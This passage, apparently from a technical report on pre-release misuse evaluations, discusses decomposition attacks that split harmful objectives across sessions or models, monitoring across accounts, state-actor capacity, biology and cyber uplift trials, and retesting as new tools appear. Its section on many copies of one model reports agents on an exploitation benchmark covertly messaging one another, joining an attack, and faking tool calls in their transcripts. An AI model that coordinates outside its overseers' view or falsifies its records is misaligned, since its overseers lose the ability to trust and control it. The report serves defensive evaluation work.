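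The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful objectives in one request, over several turns, or over separate sessions. The average success rate was 18.7% with one request, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% over separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. Each run used only one model family, so the study shows what happens when a model sees only part of a task, but it did not test pairing models with different abilities.

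In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same weak model for 600 harmful objectives and changed only the model that answered its questions. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, answers from larger models tended to be more useful. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, the highest rate of the eight models, but its answers were still competitive. A tester who counts partial refusals as successes could therefore overrate the safeguard. Four language models judged which of two results was more helpful, so the study ranks models but does not establish whether any result would have worked.

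Liao and colleagues also prove that, for *k* questions, the probability of a harmful combined result differs by at most √(*k*Δ/2) from what it would be if the model matched its training data perfectly. Here Δ, which is not the uplift defined above, measures how far the model falls short of that match on each answer. The bound is of little use for long answers. With five answers of 300 tokens and a shortfall of 0.01 per token, Δ is 3 and the bound is 2.7, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The case that larger models add more risk therefore depends on the experiments.

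*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a safeguarded frontier model raised weaker open models' scores on hazardous tasks.

### Detection across accounts and providers

A developer can also try to detect a harmful task by looking at many requests together. Brown and colleagues kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 of them, and had a language model judge them as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. False alarms increased when only a few of a harmful user's requests were suspicious.

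Isak and Dressman propose a checklist for each user. After each session, the system permanently ticks off any dangerous component the model actually supplied. It flags the user once the ticked components make up a set fraction of what some kind of attack requires. Ordinary sessions can't dilute this record, as they would an average or a summary. But experts have to write the checklist, so an attack they didn't foresee may leave no ticks.

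Both systems need to identify which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor working from requests alone cannot reliably stop such misuse without blocking many ordinary users. The paper suggests linking identities, making new accounts costly, or controlling how people use the answers.

Some actors already use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to do this, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds the case of a Chinese influence operator. Companies can sometimes match their records. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged.

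OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have a channel for sharing such information, the industry nonprofit Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes them using it to detect competitors who copy their models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a broader case for sharing information, including about biological and cyber misuse. Even complete sharing between companies would miss work done on an open model running on the user's own computer, because no provider would have a record of it. A developer that counts monitoring among its safeguards should therefore also test how much protection remains when the monitor has access to only some of the requests.

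### Counting the sets

Suppose 200 models are available. They make 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198/6 = 1,313,400 triples. Counting each assignment of jobs to models separately doubles the number of pairs and multiplies the number of triples by six. At $3,000 per configuration, the price in the invented campaign, testing every pair in a single arrangement would cost about $60 million, and every triple about $3.9 billion.

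A developer can leave out every set that doesn't contain its own model, because those sets exist whether or not it releases anything. This leaves 199 pairs, which cost about $600,000 to test, and 19,701 triples, which cost about $59 million. The developer can then reduce the list to one set by combining its model with the strongest unrestricted model and the best specialist tools for the task. It runs that set with and without its own model, and the difference in results is the model's marginal contribution.

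These are invented results for such a test:

| What the actor has | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| The new model, as released | 2 |
| Open model and specialist tools | 30 |
| Open model, specialist tools and the new model as released | 48 |
| The new model with refusals removed, and specialist tools | 55 |

The new model's marginal contribution is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way at 300 independent runs per row. Tested alone, the model looks safe at 2%, but its safeguards lower this actor's result by only 7 points compared with a version that never refuses. All four rows together cost $12,000.

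This reduction assumes that the strongest model is also the best partner, which wasn't true in the 2024 experiments. On flawed code, Mixtral alone did slightly better than Mistral 7B alone, but Opus reached 50% with Mistral and only 31% with Mixtral. On the hacking scripts, Mixtral was the better partner, with 22% against 5% for Mistral. Trying four partners instead of one would add $9,000 to the campaign, a small price for checking the assumption.

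It also assumes that the team has divided the work well. Brown and colleagues raised o3's result from 52.0% to 68.8% by dividing the work better, without changing o3. The team should put equal effort into the set without its own model, because a badly set-up baseline makes the new model's contribution look too large. A single set also leaves out combinations of two commercial models, which may matter if one has a skill the other lacks.

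Marginal contributions can mislead when several developers rely on them. Suppose either of two new models would raise the open set's score from 30% to 48%, and adding both would raise it no further. The model released second has a marginal contribution of zero, and so does the first if its developer repeats the test after the second release. Yet withdrawing both would lower the actor's score by 18 points. Small increases can also accumulate, so if every developer accepts an increase of 4 points, five releases can raise the score by 20. A team should therefore report the score of the whole set alongside the difference, and repeat the test when better models become available to combine with its own.

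### If open models are about to catch up

Measuring what a closed model adds may seem pointless if open models will soon have the same ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind closed ones. The paper also notes that other open models of the time did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical biology knowledge. At least on that test, releasing gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download.

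If an open model already does the task, the objection is right, and the test will show a marginal contribution near zero. But an open model expected next year can't help anyone today, and six months to a year is long enough for someone to cause harm and for defenders to fix software or improve screening. Closed models will also have improved by then, so there may always be some tasks that only they can do.

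As open models catch up with stronger models, combinations of the two can become more dangerous for a while, because the open models have become more capable. Combined with Opus, Llama 2 70B produced flawed code 43% of the time, compared with 4% for the 13B version. The stronger model's marginal contribution would shrink only once the open model could do most of the task alone. A developer who justifies a release by saying that open models are catching up should therefore name an existing open model and test it on the same tasks.

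### Many copies of one model

In Jones and colleagues' formal model, a set containing only copies of one AI model is equivalent to a single copy, since a copy has no ability or willingness that the original lacks. This leaves out what copies can do by working at the same time. Jones and colleagues mention that one model on a social network might have little effect while many copies could dominate it. Copies can also share what they learn, and some can take risks that would ruin their own task but help the others.

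The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents all installed software from the same internal store. Some, usually ones with tasks that were accidentally impossible, noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages.

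About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods.

METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But METR didn't run the experiments that would confirm this, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The group never found a general way to fool the benchmark's scorer during the period METR studied, so some of the coordination may have been wasted effort.

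Whatever the size of the gain, the benchmark treated each agent as a separate test subject when many of them were working as a group. A score for one isolated agent would not have described the system OpenAI was running. Communication between agents also undermines any limit on the failure rate that assumes independent runs. If 1,200 agents share their discoveries, the results may be closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of an agent.

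A team can test different numbers of copies of a model, such as 1, 10 and 100, each with and without a shared channel. A group should be compared with the same number of isolated copies, because extra attempts alone raise the chance of success. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a task, at least one of 100 isolated copies will solve it about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

Suppose that groups of 100 with a shared channel succeed in 9 trials out of 10. This doesn't show that communication helped, because the confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, which includes the 63% success rate without communication. With 27 successes in 30 trials, the interval would be about 73% to 98%. But 30 trials of a single task take 3,000 runs and cost $30,000, so a team could afford this only for the few tasks that matter most.

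Teams that intend to test single agents should check that the agents are isolated. They can put a unique marker in one agent's environment and search the other agents' logs for it, although this won't catch a channel the agents open later. The agents' transcripts may not be reliable evidence either. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the fakes it noticed were small trials, but it could have missed more skilful ones. Teams should therefore record network traffic and access to shared services on systems the agents cannot change.

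## Allowing for state programs that evaluators cannot imitate

Some governments can employ 1,000 specialists for three years and combine a model with data, laboratories and equipment that outside testers don't have. An evaluator can afford to run 100 copies of a model together, but not to employ that many specialists. Test plans therefore usually include only actors much weaker than the strongest ones who might use the model.

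RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, offers a scale for describing these actors. RAND, a US research organisation, worked with security experts to sort attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), so that developers could decide whom to protect their models' weights against. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same categories for the protection of research secrets. These are the rough upper limits for a single operation in each category:

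| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1 capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
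| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets don't include what an actor already has. In the top two categories, this includes vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND points out that a state can use the same tools in many operations, so one more attack costs much less than building everything from scratch.

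The categories describe people breaking into computer systems, so they apply only roughly to weapons programs, which also need materials, factories and test sites. But readers of a test plan learn much more from "OC4" than from "well-resourced actor".

### People, weeks and money

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with sensitive laboratory work. Its 153 participants each had 39 four-hour sessions available over eight weeks and attended 37 on average. That adds up to about 22,600 hours, or 11 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

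Developers' own trials use better-qualified people for much less time. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, one exercise paired six biologists with six specialists in using language models. The pairs worked for 16 hours, a total of 192 person-hours, or about a tenth of a person-year. An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years, about nine times as much as the laboratory trial and a thousand times as much as the exercise. An OC5 operation lasting three years takes 3,000 person-years.

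RAND collected public figures on whole state cyber programs. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber program, and a remark by the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures come from leaks, budgets and officials' statements and don't all measure the same thing, so they only show the order of magnitude of state programs.

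Weapons programs have been even larger. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands.

The invented campaign has an OC3 budget of $1 million. Even a state with an OC5 budget of $1 billion could test only 333,000 of the campaign's configurations, or 2% of the list. But the state needs only one configuration that works, and it can spend years improving that one.

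### What a larger budget would buy

More money would let evaluators use enough tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $500,000. An evaluator with an OC4 budget could pay for that 20 times.

Spending more money can shorten an evaluation only so much. A team can speed up a search by dividing it among many agents, but cells take time to grow, and an intelligence officer may need months to win someone's trust. If an evaluation took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came in.

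Evaluators can buy some hands-on skill by paying experienced people to take part in trials. But a trial needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. Recruiting 780 graduate students is expensive but possible. For some kinds of weapons work, only a handful of people in the world have the relevant skill, so evaluators could not fill such a trial at any budget. They can instead give each specialist many small tasks, which yields more data but only about short pieces of work.

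Evaluators can't buy classified knowledge. The staff in an OC5 operation know things that the public literature won't contain for years, and a state could fine-tune a model on its own secret reports. Outside testers can't tell which gaps in the staff's knowledge the model would fill. They can also overestimate the risk by treating an answer as alarming when the staff would find it elementary.

Some materials and facilities are easier to get. Hong and colleagues gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of reagents, so their study left out acquiring materials and setting up the laboratory. An evaluator with more money could add those stages for ordinary supplies, but not for materials that governments control or for a factory.

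International treaties ban the development of biological and chemical weapons, so evaluators test stand-ins. Hong and colleagues had participants work with a harmless virus, and Anthropic's 16-hour exercise was about protecting a crop from disease. A larger budget pays for better stand-ins, but evaluators still have to guess how well the results carry over to a real weapon. Cyber evaluators are less constrained because they can make a simulated network as realistic as their budget allows.

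Evaluators also don't know what a state is trying to achieve. According to RAND, dedicated teams in the most capable states tailor their research and operations to each organisation they target. An evaluator with more money can test more targets, but can't tell whether they include the state's actual target.

The last obstacle is that nobody can check a test's predictions against the outcome. An evaluator can see whether an agent finds the hidden file in a hacking exercise, but never learns whether a model sped up a secret program as predicted. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts also agreed less about what the stronger attackers, OC4 and OC5, can do than about what weaker ones can. Spending more on testing doesn't help, because the missing information is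 secret.

### Trials with novices and experts

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded and what people expected in advance.

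| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three main tasks: result | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Three main tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| Three main tasks: assumed in planning the trial | 40.4 | 18.8 |
| Growing cells (one of the three): result | 68.8 | 55.3 |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

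The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to pool all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence, and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

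The trial is weak evidence about experts, because a novice may be unable to use the information a model provides. The models often got details wrong in the most technical task, and a trained biologist would have caught some of those errors. Participants also used the models lightly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, and the heaviest user used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 2% of what the UK AI Security Institute has allowed for a single attempt at a cyber task. The models were from mid-2025, and participants had no tools for automating the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

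Experts may gain more from a model than novices do, even though they already know more. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise and more skill at prompting it. The groups were small, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet, but the finding is a reason not to treat a small benefit for novices as an upper limit for other users.

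A model reaches CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if it can functionally replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

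The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from the 16-hour crop exercise. Three of the six pairs included a plant-disease specialist, and the other three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

All six pairs used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. If the six pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The graders guessed the time saved, since nobody did the same work without AI.

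However, reviewers rarely saw ideas they considered new, and the model went along with plans containing flaws it had already identified. In a separate trial of weapons scenarios, five three-person teams produced plans that all had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test the biological designs in reality. It also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

### Spending curves

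Cyber tests provide the best evidence about larger budgets, because testers can raise the token limit and check the result automatically. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Its performance was still rising at that limit. AISI reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

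With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. A state would face real defences, but it would also bring its own staff, tools and perhaps existing access to the target, so the simulation could overstate or understate what a state could do with the model.

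A spending curve shows how success changes as the token limit rises. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the best current models on cyber tasks (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8% of the tasks in the same set were solved only with a limit of 10 million tokens or more. McFadyen and colleagues also ran ten-million-token attempts on mathematics and command-line tasks, and several of those curves kept rising too.

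An evaluator could try to extend the curve to a budget it can't afford. In cyber tasks, UK AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time at 50 million tokens, which cost $250 at the assumed price, and each doubling adds 4 points. Someone who spends $10,000 per attempt gets 40 times as many tokens, or 5.3 doublings. Extending the line gives a success rate of 61% at that budget and 88% at $1 million per attempt.

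The second prediction goes 4,000 times beyond the data. The line must flatten by the time the success rate reaches 100%, and it may flatten much earlier, as it did on HealthBench. AISI thinks the gains are strongest where agents can check their own work, as in coding and hacking, and may be weaker where feedback is slow or noisy. Feedback in weapons development may take weeks and require a laboratory, so a curve from a hacking test is a poor guide to it.

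A team can test the method on its own data by fitting the line to runs below 10 million tokens and predicting the results at 100 million. If the prediction is badly off, extending the line further would be pointless. AISI lists how to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones as an open question and is developing methods for it.

Predicting the cost of long tasks from the cost of short ones is also still unreliable. AISI found that an agent's token use grows with the time a skilled human would need, as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. These figures are inconsistent, because if a one-minute task takes 10,000 tokens, a 40-hour task would take 24 million at an exponent of 1 and about 2 million at 0.7. The exponent may instead describe how human time grows with token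 use, which would give a figure much closer to billions. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, a forecast of what a month-long operation would cost could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

A spending curve also measures only one kind of spending, so it doesn't show what a state would gain by adding specialists, private data or months of fine-tuning.

### Panels, single steps and classified testing

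Most judgments about state programs rely on expert panels, which rarely find out whether they were right. The laboratory trial did allow forecasts to be checked. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their forecast for the group with AI was about five times too high. Since they were this far off in a trial with a clear pass mark and known participants, a panel's estimates about a secret weapons program should have wide error bars.

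The bias can run in either direction. Hong and colleagues also found that novices were much better than expected at growing cells, which experts think of as a skill that takes personal instruction. A team can learn how far to trust its panel by having it forecast several results that will soon be known. The team should also not let panellists grade their own work. In Anthropic's tests, for example, expert testers judged the weapons scenarios they had produced with the model to be largely feasible.

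Testing single steps gives more solid results. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on unpublished measurements of RNA sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the correct answers were known but could not have been in the model's training data. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, mostly strong candidates in its field. Mythos 5 predicted the measurements better than 90% of these people. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but insufficient for designing something dangerous.

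It is hard to predict whether a whole program will succeed from results on single steps. If a project has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time, all ten succeed in one pass about 11% of the time. But an actor who notices each failure and can try every step up to three times will finish about 92% of the time with the same model. The difference comes from patience, money and the ability to recognise a failed step, which a state is likely to have. A report on single steps should therefore give the success rate for one attempt and for several, and explain how an actor would know that a step had failed.

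Government testers can use classified knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. Its staff can recognise a correct answer that no public expert could confirm, which removes one of the obstacles. By contrast, in June 2025 the Commerce Department asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact for testing commercial models, to lead unclassified evaluations.

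Testers with classified access know their own country's program but may not know the one they are worried about. Treaties also bar them from building a banned weapon to see whether a model's advice works. Outsiders usually learn only the conclusion, if that, so they can't tell how many configurations the testers tried or how hard they worked on elicitation. A developer that relies on such a test could at least publish the model version, how many staff worked on the test and for how many weeks, and whether refusals were switched off, since none of this would reveal weapons information.

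### Whether states gain anything

One view is that the gap hardly matters, because the states that evaluators can't imitate already have what a model would offer. A country with a long-running weapons program employs the specialists that CB-2 is about. Its scientists know more than the public literature contains, while reviewers found that Mythos 5 mostly recombined published work. Anthropic calls rare expert talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, but it may not limit these countries.

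The opposing view is that states would gain speed, scale and secrecy. Even if the model adds no new knowledge, a team that does 70 days of planning in two days can try many more ideas. Leading cyber powers can already run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and agents that replace some of the staff would let them run more. A program with fewer people is also easier to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on protecting AI research worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation, and recommended limiting how many know the whole picture. Limiting this knowledge would also help a government conceal a weapons program.

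These arguments mostly apply to different states. The first is most convincing for a few countries with mature programs, and weakest for cyber operations, where scale matters a lot and experts are always scarce. Neither applies to a government that has money and laboratories but lacks specialists. That government could gain what CB-2 describes, and evaluators should probably worry about it more than about the largest powers. A trial could also imitate it better by giving competent scientists from a neighbouring field a good laboratory, a large token budget and several months.

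Developers' thresholds cover state programs poorly. OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help for novices, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, so both leave states out. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold includes well-resourced teams but depends on whether the model can replace missing experts. A model that only made an existing state team five times faster would not cross that threshold, although Anthropic says it is concerned about such acceleration and has added safeguards for it.

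Those safeguards may not constrain a state either. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe that states are currently making this a priority. If one did, the relevant configuration would be the model without refusals, fine-tuned on secret data and run by specialists. Testing the evaluator's strongest configuration gives an upper bound on what the state could do only if that configuration is at least as capable as the state's, and here it almost certainly isn't.

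A test plan can allow for the gap by recording the highest capacity imitated for each resource. The invented campaign has an OC3 budget but runs for only a few weeks, uses public knowledge and has no laboratory, so a single label of "OC3" would overstate it. Listing the resources separately shows readers that the campaign provides some evidence about what a criminal group could do with tokens and scaffolds, and almost none about a state laboratory.

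## Retesting as new tools and scaffolds appear after release

People keep building tools and scaffolds after a model's release, so a record of what a test campaign imitated also goes out of date. A finished campaign covers a shrinking share of the ways people use the model, even though its weights stay the same.

Suppose the invented campaign has tested every pair of its 12 tools, with both switched on in at least one configuration. That makes 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs. If five new tools then come out, the 17 tools make 17 × 16/2 = 136 pairs, of which the campaign has tested 49%. If it had also tested every group of three original tools, it would now have covered 220 of 680 groups, or 32%.

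The loss is smaller if the team measures full pairwise coverage, which includes cases where one or both tools are off. Every old run then counts as a run with the new tools off, so coverage falls only to 394 of 544 combinations, or 72%.

The team can restore full pairwise coverage of the 17 tools with eight configurations. One configuration has every tool off. Each tool is on in four of the other seven, and no two tools have the same set of four. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so every pair of tools is on together in at least one configuration. Because the sets differ, each tool in a pair is also on without the other at least once. If the other factors stay at one level, this costs $24,000.

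### How fast tools appear

The dominant open standard for giving tools to agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as reading files or querying a database, and any scaffold that supports the protocol can call them (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *ADR*). A tool released today therefore works with a model from last year, without a special connector or retraining.

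Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. A language model removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and Stein dropped servers that didn't clearly describe their tools, which left 19,388 servers.

The language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

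| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Server downloads per month | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| New servers written with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

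The study covers only public tools, and its counts are cumulative, so they include tools that people may have abandoned. Stein uses downloads as a proxy for use, but had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads record installations rather than calls, and the study treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. It also misses many remotely hosted servers and the connectors built into chat products. IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery but 90% of downloads, so the download figures probably overstate software work a little.

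Even so, the number of tools is growing too fast to test them one by one. A 36-fold increase in 13 months means it doubles about every two and a half months. If that continued, a campaign that covered every public tool on release day would cover about a fifth of public tools six months later, and about 4% of the pairs. A set of 22 configurations could still cover every pair among 177,436 tools, but each configuration would offer the agent about 90,000 tools at once, and agents already do worse with 158 tools than with a short list of relevant ones.

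Testers therefore have to cover the different kinds of tools in proportion to their use. Action tools make up 36% of public tools but 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as a web browser or a command line, make up 14% of public tools but 45% of downloads. A random sample of public tools would contain too few of both kinds. Action tools matter particularly for propensity tests, because an agent that can only read and analyse may deceive its user but can't, for example, delete the user's database.

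### What outsiders added to released models

New scaffolds can raise a released model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an independent researcher's system that collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle, with 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some answers start from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some from a program that the model writes. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and pick two answers, because the benchmark allows two guesses.

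Another system, by a company called Poetiq, repeatedly refines an answer. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, confirmed its result with Gemini 3 Pro. These are the official scores and the cost per puzzle:

| System | Main model | Model alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% at $1.90 | 72.9% at $38.99 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% at $0.81 | 54% at $31 |

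(Land's abstract says Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 54.0%, but a table in the same paper shows that this was the score of Poetiq's system.) Land's system multiplied the odds of success by about 2.4, and Poetiq's by about 2.6.

Not all of Land's 20 points come from the scaffold. The system also uses two other companies' models, and a combination of models can do better than any one of them. It also spends about $39 per puzzle, roughly 20 times the $1.90 for GPT-5.2. Since $39 is very little to someone attempting a dangerous task, a tester who measured GPT-5.2 only at $1.90 would have missed what a user willing to spend more could get.

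A better scaffold can raise a model's score and cost less to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with a standard scaffold and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The difference shows how far a score might move if a feature like this arrived after testers had finished, although both results are from the model's launch and don't measure a gain over time.

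Testers could have caught part of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 at launch. Land had developed the main ideas on earlier models, then assembled the final system with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December 2025 and submitted it on the 15th. Poetiq also ran its existing system on GPT-5.2 and reports scoring 75% without adjusting it for the new model, though not on the official test, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. A team that keeps the best public scaffolds from the last model can run them on the next one before its release.

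ARC Prize notes that such systems are specific to one kind of task, and that general versions would need some way to check answers. The puzzles include worked examples to check against, and hacking tasks can often be checked too, because an attack either works or fails. A biology plan usually gives no such feedback, so gains after release may be smaller in biology.

### Logs, triggers and first tests

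A team can tell what has changed only if it knows exactly what it tested. For each run, it should log the model version, provider, scaffold version, system prompt, token budget, whether refusals were on, and the full transcript. It should also log each tool's version and description, since a tool server can change after publication and keep the same name.

Testers can use logs of real use to find combinations that the campaign missed. Li and colleagues built a logging system at Uber that runs on more than 7,200 computers and handles over 10,000 agent sessions a day. It records the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, every tool call with its arguments and result, and the MCP servers and software packages installed at the time. The list of installed servers and packages matters because a team has to know which tools were available as well as which ones the agent called. The system reads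 the local files of three coding tools, so it misses anything that people do elsewhere. A company can collect these logs from its own staff, but a model developer would need to protect its customers' privacy.

These events should trigger a retest:

| Event | How the team finds out | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| A new class of tool | Monthly search of public registries | The strongest setup, with and without the tool |
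| A new best public scaffold | Leaderboards and product releases | The new scaffold and the old best one, on the same tasks |
| Fine-tuning access | The developer's own release plans | Versions trained not to refuse and trained for the task |
| Observed misuse | Usage logs, incident reports, public forums | The reported setup, then copies with one factor changed |
| Six months since the last test | Calendar | The strongest setup and the eight tool configurations |

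The developer controls fine-tuning access, so that retest can finish before access opens. For the other events, the team usually has to retest afterward. Public registries can give some warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its product and eight months before OpenAI did.

A retest should start with the capabilities closest to their danger thresholds, then cover the tasks that the model failed for a reason the new tool or scaffold might remove. If an agent failed 20 tasks because it lost track of its earlier work, evaluators should test a scaffold with better memory on those tasks straight away, but they can test a faster search tool later.

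Suppose the model failed 60 of its 100 tasks in all three attempts. Running those 60 three more times with the new tool costs $1,800, but the team should spend another $1,800 rerunning them without it as a control. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three attempts in a row, and then a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in the next three, so the new tool would seem to have helped even if it did nothing. The control runs also reveal changes on the provider's side. ARC Prize expects developers to move refinement loops behind their own interfaces, where a tester would see the same model name and a different score.

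Rerunning only the failed tasks can reveal gains from a new tool but not losses. That is fine for estimating the most an actor could do. For a propensity test, the team should run a fresh sample of ordinary tasks, since the new tool may make the model behave better on some and worse on others.

### Triggers in the EU Code and in developers' frameworks

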